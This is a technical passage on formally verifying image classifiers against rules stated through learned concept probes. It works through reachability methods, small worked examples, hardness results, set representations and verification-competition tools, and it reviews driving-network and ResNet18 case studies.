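The formula in the 2025 appendix has different indices. With $L$ as the last layer, and otherwise in the notation above, it reads

$$P_{L-1} = H_L, \qquad P_i = f_{i-1 \to i}^{-1}(P_{i+1}) \cap H_i.$$

The map $f_{i-1 \to i}$ goes from layer $i-1$ to layer $i$, so its preimage takes a set at layer $i$ and returns one at layer $i-1$. But $P_{i+1}$ should be a set at layer $i+1$, and the half-spaces in $H_i$ are at layer $i$. If these layers have different numbers of neurons, their vectors have different numbers of coordinates.

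Renumbering the sets does not solve the problem, because the starting line places $P_{L-1}$ one layer later than its index, at layer $L$, while the preimage places $P_i$ one layer earlier than its index. The starting line also leaves out any concept at layer $L-1$, since the next set in the recursion is $P_{L-2}$. Replacing the map with $f_{i \to i+1}$ and starting from $P_L = H_L$ fixes these errors, and the theorem's conclusion then holds.

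The other error is that Lemma 2 uses the half-space for the class "stop sign" as if it were one more concept. Taken literally, the lemma gives the region of red, octagonal inputs that the network accepts as stop signs, which are the inputs that obey the rule. A counterexample must have all the concepts but not the class, as Dankworth and Schwalbe correctly state just before the lemma. The recursion must therefore start from "not stop sign", which is a union of half-spaces if the network picks the class with the highest score.

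For the rule "not octagonal implies not stop sign", the recursion starts from the "stop sign" side at the output and uses the "not octagonal" side at layer 3.

### From a latent region to an input

Every counterexample produces a vector in $P_1$, but $P_1$ may also contain vectors that no permitted input produces, because the recursion does not use the perturbation ball. Any permitted input that produces a vector in $P_1$ breaks the rule, so the search still has to find such an input or show that none exists.

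When $P_1$ is empty, no input breaks the rule, so no search is necessary. Forets and Schilling used an empty preimage to prove that their network for $x^2/20$ never outputs a negative number.

Some spurious points are easy to remove. If layer 1 ends with ReLUs, its activations cannot be negative, so one can discard every point of $P_1$ with a negative coordinate. At later layers, the next step back through ReLUs removes such points automatically. In Forets and Schilling's two-dimensional classifier, removing them eliminates an entire piece of the preimage.

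There are several ways to look for an input that leads to the rest of $P_1$:

- Continuing the recursion back to the pixels and intersecting the result with the perturbation ball gives the exact set of counterexamples.
- Computing the ball's reachable set at layer 1 and checking whether it overlaps $P_1$ shows whether a counterexample exists.
- Changing the pixels by gradient steps that move $f_{\to 1}(x)$ toward $P_1$ may find a counterexample but cannot prove that there is none.

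The speedup that Dankworth and Schwalbe expect is in computing $P_1$, which they call the first part of the search. If the earliest probe sits near the output, the remaining search for an input still has to cover most of the network.

An approximate preimage can replace the exact one, but what one can conclude from it depends on whether it is too large or too small. *PREMAP* (2024) computes both under-approximations and over-approximations of a preimage within a bounded input region. For a concept-based rule, one could treat the probes as additional outputs and use the perturbation ball as the input region. An empty over-approximation would then prove the rule, and any point in the under-approximation would be a counterexample. If only the under-approximation is empty, the rule would remain undecided.

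### The forward version

The forward version starts from the perturbation ball $B$ and cuts the reachable set at every layer that has a probe:

$$Q_0 = B, \qquad Q_i = f_{i-1 \to i}(Q_{i-1}) \cap H_i.$$

To check the stop-sign rule, one computes the ball's reachable set at layer 1 and keeps the part in the "red" half-space. One then propagates that part to layer 3, keeps what lies in the "octagonal" half-space, and checks whether any of it reaches the "not stop sign" side at layer 4.

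An identity that Forets and Schilling list connects this procedure to the backward one. For any function $f$, input set $X$ and output set $Y$,

$$f(X) \cap Y = f\left(X \cap f^{-1}(Y)\right).$$

Cutting a reachable set after a layer thus gives the same result as removing the inputs that the layer would map outside the cut and then applying the layer. Applying this identity at every layer shows that $Q_n$ contains exactly the outputs of the counterexamples in the ball. If the computation is exact, $Q_n$ has no spurious points and is empty only if the rule holds throughout the ball.

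The two procedures can also be combined at an intermediate layer $i$. $Q_i$ contains the vectors from permitted inputs that satisfy all conditions up to layer $i$, and $P_i$ contains the vectors that satisfy all conditions from layer $i$ on. A counterexample exists exactly when the two sets overlap.

In the forward direction, the analysis cannot follow each concept separately and intersect the results at the end. The reachable set of an intersection lies inside the intersection of the reachable sets, but it can be smaller. For example, the reachable sets of a concept's "present" and "absent" sides can overlap after a ReLU step, even though no vector was on both sides.

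An output in $Q_n$ proves that a counterexample exists but does not identify the input that produced it. Yang and colleagues solve this by storing two sets of corners for each piece of the reachable set, one at the current layer and one at the input. Whenever a ReLU splits a piece, their algorithm splits both versions. The network is linear on each piece, so the two sets of corners still correspond, and the algorithm can trace any part of the output that breaks the rule back to the inputs that produced it.

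They also describe a faster method for falsification, which is exact only for the neurons with the most influence on the output. When any other neuron splits a piece, the method keeps the part with more corners and discards the other. The remaining pieces are still reachable, so any counterexample in them is real. The discarded parts might contain others, so finding none in the remaining pieces does not prove the rule.

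### A worked example

A network with two inputs and one hidden layer is small enough to analyze completely. Both inputs range from 0 to 2, which makes the permitted set a perturbation ball of radius 1 around (1, 1) in the maximum norm. The network computes

$$z_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad z_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad s = 2z_1 - z_2 + 0.75$$

and outputs "stop" when $s$ is positive. An input counts as red if $z_1 \ge 0.5$, and the rule to check is "red implies stop".

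The original input (1, 1) gives $z = (1, 0)$ and $s = 2.75$, so it is red and the network outputs "stop". The input (1, 0) gives $z = (0, 1)$ and $s = -0.25$. It is an ordinary adversarial example, but it is not red, so it does not break the rule.

To check all other inputs, the forward version first applies the linear step, which turns the square into a diamond with corners (−1, 0), (1, 2), (3, 0) and (1, −2). The ReLUs turn the diamond into a quadrilateral with corners (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 2) and (3, 0). Keeping only the points with $z_1 \ge 0.5$ removes the corners (0, 0) and (0, 1) and creates new ones at (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 1.5).

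The score is linear in $z$, so its minimum over the remaining region is at a corner. The score is 1.75 at (0.5, 0), 0.25 at (0.5, 1.5), 0.75 at (1, 2) and 6.75 at (3, 0). All four values are positive, which proves the rule. Without the cut, the region would still include the corner (0, 1), where the score is −0.25.

The same proof works directly in input space. The red inputs are those with $x_1 + x_2 \ge 1.5$. This region has an area of 2.875, out of 4 for the whole square. Within it, the input to the first ReLU is at least 0.5, so this ReLU never switches off and $z_1$ equals $x_1 + x_2 - 1$. The score becomes

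$$s = 2(x_1 + x_2) - 1.25 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2).$$

This function is concave because a ReLU of a linear expression is convex and the formula subtracts it. A concave function on a polygon has its minimum at a corner, which here is (1.5, 0), where $s = 0.25$.

Checking only the corners would not have worked on the whole square, where the first ReLU is unstable and $s$ is not concave. The score is 0.75, 0.75, 2.75 and 6.75 at the square's four corners, but it is negative at (1, 0), in the middle of an edge. The concept cut removes the misclassified inputs and also fixes the sign of the first ReLU. The second ReLU remains unstable because $x_1 - x_2$ still ranges from −2 to 2 among the red inputs.

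The backward version starts with $s \le 0$, which means $z_2 \ge 2z_1 + 0.75$. Together with $z_1 \ge 0.5$, this defines $P_1$, an infinite wedge with its tip at (0.5, 1.75). The rule holds even though the wedge is not empty. For example, the wedge contains (0.5, 2), but the only input that produces this vector is (1.75, −0.25), which lies outside the square.

Both coordinates are positive throughout the wedge, so both ReLUs are active and the preimage is a single piece:

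$$x_1 + x_2 \ge 1.5, \qquad x_1 + 3x_2 \le 1.25.$$

Subtracting the first inequality from the second gives $2x_2 \le -0.25$, so $x_2$ is at most −0.125, which no permitted input satisfies. If the search used the "stop" side of the class by mistake, $P_1$ would contain (1, 0), the latent vector of the original input, and the search would report a correctly classified input as a counterexample.

The backward calculation also gives the smallest change that breaks the rule. The counterexample closest to (1, 1) is (1.625, −0.125), at a distance of 1.125 in the maximum norm. The closest misclassified input is (0.875, 0.125), at a distance of 0.875. A ball around (1, 1) with a radius of at least 0.875 but less than 1.125 therefore contains ordinary adversarial examples but no counterexample to the rule.

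Interval arithmetic is too coarse to prove the rule here, even with the concept cut. Among the red inputs, $z_1$ ranges from 0.5 to 3 and $z_2$ from 0 to 2. Combining the smallest $z_1$ with the largest $z_2$ gives only $s \ge -0.25$. This is again the spurious latent point (0.5, 2), which no input reaches because $z_2$ is at most 1.5 when $z_1$ is 0.5. The cut still tightens the bound, which is $s \ge -1.25$ when the intervals cover the whole square.

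A linear bound on the second ReLU preserves some of the connection between $z_1$ and $z_2$. For inputs between −2 and 2, the ReLU lies on or below the straight line from (−2, 0) to (2, 2), so $z_2 \le (x_1 - x_2 + 2)/2$. Substituting this bound gives

$$s \ge 1.5x_1 + 2.5x_2 - 2.25,$$

and the right-hand side has a minimum of exactly 0 over the red region, at (1.5, 0). This just fails to prove that $s$ is positive. Treating the two sides of the second ReLU as separate cases settles the matter, with minimum scores of 0.25 where $x_1 \ge x_2$ and 1.75 where $x_1 \le x_2$.

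### Cuts can disconnect the forward region

In this example, the forward region is a single polygon at every stage. In general, it need not be a polytope, since a ReLU layer can make it non-convex. It can also become disconnected, because intersecting a non-convex region with a half-space can split it. This contradicts Dankworth and Schwalbe's argument that the intersection keeps the region connected.

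If a layer maps a scalar input $x$ between −1 and 1 to $(x, -x)$, its possible outputs form the line segment from (−1, 1) to (1, −1), which is a polytope. The ReLUs then send the half with positive $x$ to the horizontal axis and the other half to the vertical axis. The result is an L-shape from (1, 0) to the origin and up to (0, 1), which is connected but not convex.

If the probe classifies a vector as red when $z_1 + z_2 \ge 0.5$, the cut removes the corner of the L and leaves two disconnected segments. The segment on the horizontal axis, from (0.5, 0) to (1, 0), corresponds to inputs of at least 0.5. The segment on the vertical axis, from (0, 0.5) to (0, 1), corresponds to inputs of at most −0.5.

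The result also holds if the segment is widened into a strip where the sum of the two coordinates lies between −0.2 and 0.2. The ReLUs send this strip to parts of the two axes and a small triangle at the origin. The cut removes the triangle and again leaves two separate pieces.

A search that assumes the region is connected can miss counterexamples. Suppose the network outputs "stop" when $s = z_1 - z_2 + 0.25$ is positive. The score $s$ is at least 0.75 on the horizontal piece and at most −0.25 on the vertical one. Every input that leads to the vertical piece therefore violates "red implies stop", but a search of only the horizontal piece would find no violation.

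Linear layers and ReLUs keep a connected set connected, and cutting a convex set with a half-space leaves a convex set, which is also connected, so that part of the argument is correct. The argument fails only when the set is already non-convex before the cut. If no ReLU is unstable on the region, the set remains a single polytope.

An analysis can also keep the region a single polytope by replacing each reachable set with the smallest convex set that contains it before making the cut. The L-shape then becomes a triangle, and the cut leaves a quadrilateral with corners (0.5, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0.5). This over-approximation contains both real pieces and spurious latent points such as (0.5, 0.5).

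## What the computation costs and when concept constraints reduce it

Dankworth and Schwalbe expect the backward search to be efficient because it goes through the network only once, and each step needs one preimage and an easily computed intersection with half-spaces. The intersection is indeed easy to compute, because cutting a polytope with a concept half-space adds one inequality to its description, and a linear program can check whether anything remains. A linear program optimizes a linear expression under linear inequalities, which takes polynomial time. The ReLU steps are the computationally demanding part, because they can multiply the number of polytopes to cut.

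### How the pieces multiply

In *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars*, Tran, Bak and colleagues (2020) compute exact reachable sets one neuron at a time, as Yang and colleagues do, so each unstable ReLU can split a set in two. In the worst case, a layer with $N$ neurons can turn one set into $2^N$ sets, which is over a million for 20 unstable ReLUs. Max pooling can produce even more sets, because a 2 by 2 window has up to four candidates for the maximum, so $m$ windows can turn one set into $4^m$.

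The number of activation patterns also depends on the dimension of the input set. Along a line segment, each first-layer neuron changes sign at most once, so $n$ neurons produce at most $n + 1$ patterns. In a plane, the limit is $1 + n + n(n-1)/2$. Ten neurons can produce at most 11 patterns on a line and 56 in a plane, and they can produce all 1,024 only if the input set has at least ten dimensions.

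This explains how Tran, Bak and colleagues could analyze VGG16 exactly in about 64 seconds. Their input set was a segment of the line from a photograph of a bell pepper to an adversarial version of it, and its length was at most $2 \times 10^{-7}$ of the distance between the two pictures. The segment has one dimension, while a perturbation ball around a VGG16 input has 150,528, so the result is little help in estimating how long an exact analysis of such a ball would take.

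### Why no method is fast on every network

*Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) introduced a solver for linear constraints and ReLUs, and claimed that reachability for ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means that a proposed solution is quick to check, but a method guaranteed to find one in polynomial time would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) agreed with the claim and repaired flaws in both halves of the proof.

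The first half of the proof has to show that solutions are quick to check. Katz and colleagues proposed guessing an input and running the network on it, but did not show that a suitable input can always be written with reasonably few digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which side of zero each ReLU's input falls on. The network is then linear, and a linear program either finds a suitable input or shows that this combination of sides has none. Reachability therefore takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that without activation functions, the question is a single linear program.

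The second half shows that the problem is hard by translating logical formulas into networks. Each true-or-false variable becomes an input $x$. For a small $\varepsilon$, the expression

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\varepsilon - x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x + \varepsilon - 1)$$

equals $\varepsilon$ only when $x$ is 0 or 1, so a constraint on its value can force the input to be a truth value. "Not $x$" is $1 - x$, and "$x_1$ or $x_2$ or $x_3$" is $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2 - x_3)$, which is 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 otherwise. A formula made of such "or" clauses holds if all clauses are true together. Adding up the clause outputs counts the true clauses, so asking whether the sum can reach the total number of clauses is the same as asking whether the formula has a solution. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem remains this hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

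Concept conditions do not make the general problem easier, because every permitted input might have the concept, and the rule is then an ordinary reachability question. If an algorithm could always compute the region $P_1$ from the backward recursion as a short list of polytopes in polynomial time, linear programs could compare each polytope with the permitted activations at layer 1, which would solve an NP-complete problem in polynomial time. The claim of efficiency can therefore hold only for particular networks and input sets.

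The computation gets harder with both depth and input dimension. Simple enumeration can solve problems such as whether a network with $\ell$ layers and $d$ inputs ever has a positive output, but it takes time that grows exponentially with $(\ell - 1)d$. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo et al., 2025) proves that no method can do essentially better in general, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture about how long logical formulas take to solve.

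According to the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a general-purpose logic solver may check both sides of every ReLU, while Reluplex delays these splits for as long as it can. Reluplex can still need exponentially many steps, but it handles larger networks than a general-purpose solver does.

### Boxes, zonotopes, polytopes and star sets

The cost of a concept cut also depends on how the analysis stores its sets. A box records the smallest and largest value of each coordinate. A zonotope has a center and several generator vectors, and contains every point that one can reach from the center by adding the generators with weights between −1 and 1. Inequalities or corners describe a polytope. A star set looks like a zonotope but allows any linear constraints on the weights $\alpha_i$:

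$$z = c + \sum_i \alpha_i v_i, \qquad C\alpha \le d.$$

| Set | Linear map | Half-space cut | Unstable ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | usually enlarges the set | usually enlarges the set | exact |
| Zonotope | exact | usually enlarges the set | enlarges the set |
| Polytope | exact but can be slow | exact | exact if the set splits |
| Star set | exact and fast | exact and fast | exact if the set splits, larger if it does not |

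Cutting a zonotope with a half-space may leave a shape that is not a zonotope, because every zonotope is symmetric about its center. For example, cutting one corner off a square leaves a pentagon, which has no such symmetry, so the analysis has to enclose it in a larger zonotope. That zonotope may include points without the concept.

The difficulty with polytopes is converting between their two descriptions, by inequalities and by corners. In *NNV*, which presents the verification tool of that name, Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020) report that this conversion and the linear maps limit the polytope method. The method ran out of time on most of the networks they tested for ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system.

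A linear layer $u = Wz + b$ turns a star set's center into $Wc + b$ and each generator into $Wv_i$, and leaves the constraints on the weights alone. A concept condition $n \cdot z \ge k$ becomes one more constraint,

$$\sum_i \alpha_i (n \cdot v_i) \ge k - n \cdot c.$$

For an unstable ReLU, an exact analysis makes two copies of the star set and adds a constraint to each. Alternatively, it can introduce a new variable $\beta$ for the ReLU's output. If the input $a$ lies between $l < 0$ and $h > 0$, the constraints are

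$$\beta \ge 0, \qquad \beta \ge a, \qquad \beta \le \frac{h(a - l)}{h - l}.$$

Enclosing the ReLU's graph in a triangle lets the analysis keep a single set, but it adds one variable and three constraints per unstable ReLU and introduces some spurious latent points.

Because the weights $\alpha_i$ stay the same from layer to layer, a star set keeps a concept constraint even after a layer discards the direction that the concept depends on. For example, suppose $z_1$ lies between 0 and 2, $z_2$ lies between 0 and 0.5, and the concept condition is $z_1 + z_2 \ge 1$. The next layer keeps only $u = z_1$, and a skip connection later adds $z_2$ back, giving $y = u + z_2$. In the star set, $y$ is $\alpha_1 + \alpha_2$, so the stored constraint gives $y \ge 1$. An analysis that kept only the ranges $0.5 \le u \le 2$ and $0 \le z_2 \le 0.5$ would give only $y \ge 0.5$. Without the skip connection, both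 methods find the same range for $u$, so the star set has no advantage in this example.

Tran, Yang and colleagues compared several of these sets on one safety property of 45 ACAS Xu networks. Zonotopes took 3 seconds for all 45 networks but proved the property for only 2. Star sets with the triangle approximation proved it for 29 in 52 seconds. Exact star sets settled all 45 cases in 1,371 seconds, compared with 28,454 seconds for Reluplex. A concept cut would help zonotopes least, because they approximate both the cut and the ReLU loosely.

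### A probe as one more neuron

A probe computes the same kind of weighted sum as a neuron, so one can add it to the network as an extra neuron without a ReLU or outgoing connections and require its value to be non-negative. This adds one inequality and no yes-or-no variables to Lomuscio and Maganti's system of constraints.

Branch-and-bound solvers already work with half-space constraints. When they cannot decide a property, they split on an unstable ReLU, creating one subproblem for each sign of its input, as *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes. Requiring "red" amounts to splitting on the probe and keeping only the subproblem where the probe classifies the latent vector as red.

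Many solvers bound one linear expression at a time, and a multiplier lets them use the concept condition. Suppose $r$ is the probe's score minus its cutoff, so that $r \ge 0$ means "red", and $s$ is the score for "stop". If $s - \lambda r$ is positive for all permitted inputs and some $\lambda \ge 0$, then $s$ is positive for every red input. In the worked example with two inputs, $r = z_1 - 0.5$ and $s = 2z_1 - z_2 + 0.75$. Choosing $\lambda = 1$ gives

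$$s - r = z_1 - z_2 + 1.25.$$

At the corners of the reachable set, (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 2) and (3, 0), this expression equals 1.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 4.25. All four are positive, so the rule holds. Bounding $r$ and $s$ separately would not have proved it, because each is negative for some permitted inputs and positive for others.

A user can also pose the query without changing the solver. The annual verification competition uses the VNN-LIB format, in which a query describes the counterexamples to look for. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that version 2.0 of the format adds nonlinear expressions and queries about several networks at once. Their summary of the changes does not mention constraints on hidden neurons, but a concept query does not need them. The user can export the network with each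 probe's score as an additional output, then ask for an input where "red" and "octagonal" reach their cutoffs and some other class scores higher than "stop sign". Depending on its design, the solver either uses the probes to tighten bounds inside the network or only checks them at the end.

In such queries, rounding can put a score very close to a probe's cutoff on the wrong side. The 2026 competition required a counterexample's input to meet its constraints exactly. If the outputs met theirs only within a tolerance of $10^{-4}$, the tool still received full points, but the counterexample could not refute another tool's proof.

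### When the cut removes cases

A concept constraint reduces computation the most when it makes ReLUs stable by fixing the signs of their inputs. If $N$ ReLUs are unstable and the constraint stabilizes $k$ of them, the worst-case number of cases falls from $2^N$ to $2^{N-k}$. For example, stabilizing 5 of 20 unstable ReLUs lowers it from 1,048,576 to 32,768.

The actual saving can be smaller than the worst-case count suggests, because some combinations of active and inactive neurons were already impossible. Take two ReLU neurons with inputs $x - 1$ and $x - 2$, where $x$ ranges from 0 to 3. The second input can't be positive while the first is negative, so only three of the four patterns can occur. If the concept condition is $x \ge 1$, the first ReLU becomes stable and two patterns remain. The condition therefore reduces the actual count from three to two, while the worst-case count falls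 from four to two.

Whether a neuron becomes stable depends on how its weights relate to those of the probe. If the neuron's input is $g \cdot z + h$ and the concept condition is $n \cdot z \ge c$, then for any $\lambda \ge 0$,

$$g \cdot z + h \ge (g - \lambda n) \cdot z + \lambda c + h.$$

The right-hand side is easier to bound when subtracting a multiple of $n$ cancels much of $g$. This is why the cut in the worked example stabilized only one of the two ReLUs. The condition $x_1 + x_2 \ge 1.5$ has the same weights as the first ReLU's input, $x_1 + x_2 - 1$, so with $\lambda = 1$ the variables cancel completely. The second ReLU's input is $x_1 - x_2$, whose weights are perpendicular to those of the condition.

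In a layer with hundreds of neurons, the weight vectors of a probe and a neuron can easily be nearly perpendicular, so one half-space may stabilize few ReLUs. Training could align some neurons with a concept, but one would have to measure how many.

Concept constraints help even less when each activation is bounded separately. Let $M$ be the highest probe score in a box of activation vectors, and let $t_j$ be the amount by which activation $j$ alone can change the score. With activation $j$ at its least favorable value and all others at their most favorable, the score is $M - t_j$. The concept condition therefore narrows the range of activation $j$ only if $M - t_j$ is below the cutoff. If 512 activations contribute equally, each accounts for about 0.2 percent of the score's range, so unless the cutoff lies in the top 0.2 percent of that range, the smallest box around the points that satisfy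 the condition is the original box.

Apart from these geometric limits, there are three common situations in which a concept constraint removes no cases:

- Every permitted input already has the concept. In the worked example, all inputs within 0.25 of (1, 1) in the maximum norm are red, so the cut does nothing for balls up to that size. A small ball around a clear photograph of a stop sign may well be in the same position.
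- Every activation pattern in the set also occurs on the concept side. The cut then makes the pieces smaller but leaves their number unchanged.
- The probe is at a late layer and the analysis goes forward. By the time it reaches the probe, it has already split the sets in the earlier layers. The cut can discard some of the resulting pieces, but it can't recover the time that went into computing them.

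For this last reason, early concepts such as "red" are more useful in a forward analysis. In a backward analysis, a late concept such as "octagonal" is more useful, because cutting the region at that later layer leaves less to trace through the earlier ones.

### What measurements there are

Dankworth and colleagues give no running times for a reachability search in their follow-up, so the closest evidence comes from constraints that are not learned concepts. Tran, Bak and colleagues varied the length of the input segment for VGG19, a slightly deeper version of VGG16. The table gives the time in seconds for an exact analysis at six positions between the original picture (0 percent) and the adversarial one (100 percent).

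| Position | Length $10^{-7}$ | Length $2 \times 10^{-7}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 234 | 1,770 |
| 80% | 67 | 175 |
| 95% | 73 | 146 |
| 97% | 77 | 122 |
| 98% | 68 | 205 |
| 98.999% | 72 | 107 |

Halving the segment cut the analysis time by between a third and 87 percent, except for VGG16, where it saved no time and the analysis took 64 to 68 seconds in every case. A concept constraint that removed half of a segment at an early layer could have a similar effect, from very large to none depending on the network and the picture. The segments are one-dimensional, so these figures don't carry over to a full perturbation ball.

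Other tools add constraints inside the network. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, tightens its bounds with cutting planes from two earlier methods, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS. A cutting plane is a linear inequality that some spurious latent points violate but all real activation vectors satisfy, so it improves the approximation without excluding any real input. A concept constraint also excludes real inputs that lack the concept. CORA, which placed sixth, uses the property under test to repeatedly narrow the set of inputs that could be unsafe. This is closer to the backward recursion, but the constraints come from the network's outputs. The competition ranks whole tools, so its results do not measure how much either technique contributes.

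### How large a network verifiers can handle

The 2026 competition had 11 teams with 13 tools, and 3,618 queries about 553 networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams for the year before. The largest network in 2026 was VGG16, with 138 million parameters and about 150,000 input values. Its benchmark had only 18 queries, with an average time limit of 20 minutes. A network's inclusion in the competition does not mean that the tools can settle every query about it.

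The number of parameters alone doesn't predict difficulty well. One of the other networks has 67 million parameters but two inputs, and an image generator with up to 68 million parameters has five inputs. More typical image classifiers in the competition have between 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters and 3,072 or 9,408 input values.

The benchmark closest to the stop-sign example consists of three traffic-sign classifiers with 0.9 to 1.7 million parameters. The largest inputs are color images of 64 by 64 pixels, or about 12,000 values. These networks use the sign function, which outputs only whether a number is positive or negative, instead of the ReLUs in the stop-sign example. Tools had an average of 8 minutes for each of the 45 queries. A concept query on a network this size is therefore within the range that current tools attempt, but adding probes does not guarantee an answer within the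 time limit.

### Vision transformers and smooth activation functions

Vision transformers divide an image into patches and use attention layers to exchange information between them. For each pair of patches, an attention layer multiplies two vectors that both depend on the activations. A softmax turns these products into weights, which the layer multiplies by further activations. None of these steps is piecewise linear, and many transformers also replace ReLUs with smooth activation functions.

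A linear probe still defines a half-space at its own layer, but the preimage of that half-space through attention has a curved boundary. For example, if a layer computes $y = z_1 z_2$, the preimage of $y \ge 1$ is two regions, each bounded by one branch of a hyperbola. Finitely many polytopes cannot describe these regions exactly.

Splitting also helps less with smooth functions. Splitting a ReLU once produces two linear cases, so a finite number of splits gives an exact answer. Splitting the range of a smooth function leaves two shorter curves, which the analysis still has to enclose between straight lines. In 2020, NNV offered exact analysis for ReLUs but only over-approximation for the smooth sigmoid and hyperbolic tangent functions. α,β-CROWN and another competition tool, PyRAT, now use approximations of this kind to support transformers.

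Concept constraints can still help by narrowing the ranges that these approximations depend on. For a product $xy$ whose factors have ranges of width $p$ and $q$, the best linear bounds are off by at most $pq/4$. Halving one range halves this error, and halving both reduces it to a quarter. The factor of $2^k$ applies only to ReLUs the network still has.

The 2026 competition's benchmark for vision transformers has two networks with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Two other benchmarks also include vision transformers, but their networks take only four or five input values. Dankworth and colleagues trained their traffic-sign transformer with a hidden dimension of 256. In the standard design, the four weight matrices of one attention layer of that width hold 262,144 parameters, more than three times as many as either network in the vision-transformer benchmark.

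## Verification of image networks with learned concepts

Before Dankworth and Schwalbe proposed tracing half-spaces through a network, two studies had used solvers to check rules about learned concepts in large image networks. Both attached the concepts close to the output and analyzed only the layers after that point. This made the computation feasible but did not establish which activation vectors real pictures can produce.

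### Leaving out the early layers

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, studied a driving network developed by Audi. It takes a camera image and computes the car's next waypoint and the car's orientation there. One rule was that the network must never suggest steering to the far left when the road bends right.

Nobody can write "the road bends to the right" as a list of constraints on pixels. Cheng and colleagues therefore trained a second network, which they call an input property characterizer, to detect whether the road bends to the right from the first network's activations at a layer near the output. Unlike a linear probe, a characterizer can contain ReLUs, so the region it classifies as positive can be a non-convex union of polytopes.

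Let $z$ be the activation vector at that layer, $h(z)$ the characterizer's answer and $g(z)$ the output that the remaining layers compute. The solver looks for a vector $z$ in some set $S$ with

$$h(z) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad g(z) \in Y^-,$$

where $Y^-$ contains the unwanted outputs. A picture influences both the characterizer and the output only through $z$. If $S$ contains the activation vectors of all pictures and the solver finds no such $z$, the network therefore obeys the rule on every picture that the characterizer recognizes as a right bend. The solver never has to analyze the early layers. If it does find such a $z$, this may be a spurious latent point.

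The remaining layers of the Audi network consisted of ReLUs and batch normalization, which is linear after training. The solver could therefore use linear constraints with binary variables, as in Lomuscio and Maganti's method.

Mangal and colleagues attached their concepts even closer to the output. Their ResNet18 classifier sorts the pictures of RIVAL-10, a collection of 26,000 photographs from ImageNet, into ten classes, with 96.73 percent accuracy on the test pictures. The last hidden layer has 512 activations, and the only layer after it is a linear one that computes the ten class scores.

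A typical rule in this study is "if the network predicts 'truck', the picture ranks higher for 'wheels' than for 'wings'". As shown earlier, CLIP text vectors and an affine map turn each such comparison into a half-space in the classifier's latent space. A counterexample must satisfy nine linear inequalities that make "truck" the highest-scoring class and one that ranks "wings" above "wheels". Because there are no ReLUs between the concepts and the output, a linear program can check each rule without splitting cases. The solver, SCIP, took at most a few seconds per rule.

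Mangal and colleagues derived the rules from RIVAL-10's annotations for 18 concepts. They counted a concept as relevant to a class if more than 70 percent of the class's training pictures had it. Trucks have six relevant concepts, including wheels and metallic, and twelve irrelevant ones. Comparing each relevant concept with each irrelevant one gives 72 comparisons for trucks and 522 across all ten classes. For verification, they kept only comparisons that held on more than 95 percent of the training pictures.

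The concept vectors depend on how well the affine map connects the two latent spaces. Mangal and colleagues show an airplane image that ResNet18 misclassified as a ship and CLIP classified correctly. When they mapped ResNet18's activations into CLIP's space and classified the result there, they again got "ship". They present this as evidence that the map is imperfect. But the map preserved ResNet18's mistake, which is useful for analyzing ResNet18.

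### Regions built from observed activations

The choice of $S$ largely determines what such a check can prove. Cheng and colleagues point out that an analysis that allows all possible pixel values always finds counterexamples, but these look nothing like a road (they may have no texture, for instance). Mangal and colleagues had the same difficulty when they allowed every possible input. Both studies therefore built $S$ from the activations of real pictures. The simplest such region is the smallest box that contains these activations.

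A box of this kind can exclude the activation vectors of some real images. Cheng and colleagues therefore run a monitor in the car that raises a warning whenever an activation vector falls outside the box. The proof applies only while the monitor raises no warning.

The monitor may often give warnings on ordinary pictures. After $N$ independent training pictures, the chance that the next one gives a particular neuron a new minimum or maximum is at most $2/(N+1)$. Adding this bound over a layer with 512 neurons, with 2,000 training pictures, shows that up to 51% of ordinary pictures could trigger a warning. More training pictures reduce the number of warnings but also enlarge the box, which makes the rule harder to prove.

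The box also contains many spurious latent points, because it ignores how activations vary together. Suppose two neurons always have nearly equal values between 0 and 1. Their box is the whole unit square, including (0, 1) and (1, 0), which no picture produces. The problem grows quickly with the number of neurons. If 512 neurons form 256 pairs, and real pictures reach only half of each pair's square, they reach at most $2^{-256}$ of the box's volume.

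Cheng and colleagues often found boxes too coarse, so in some cases they also recorded the smallest and largest difference between neighboring neurons. In the example, requiring the two values to differ by at most 0.1 removes both false corners. Each difference adds two linear inequalities, which the monitor can check with little computation.

Using training pictures from one stretch of the German A9 highway, Cheng and colleagues could conditionally prove that the network never suggests steering to the far left when the road bends to the right. They could not prove the stronger rule that it never suggests driving straight ahead there. They suspected a limitation of the network itself, but they showed no picture that breaks the rule, so the proof may instead have failed because the region was too large.

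Mangal and colleagues compared three ways to build boxes for each class. For trucks, these were:

- one box around the activations of all pictures that the network classified as trucks
- one box around the activations of the correctly classified trucks
- 11 boxes around smaller groups of pictures that produced similar patterns of neuron activity (10 for cars)

They measured how badly a rule can fail within a box, not only whether a counterexample exists. If $u$ is the mapped activation vector, the solver maximizes $u \cdot r$, where $r$ is the text vector for "wings" minus the one for "wheels", both scaled to length 1. A positive maximum means the box contains a counterexample. Since $u \cdot r$ is the length of $u$ times the difference between its cosines with the two text vectors, a large value can come from a long $u$ as well as from a much higher cosine with the wrong concept.

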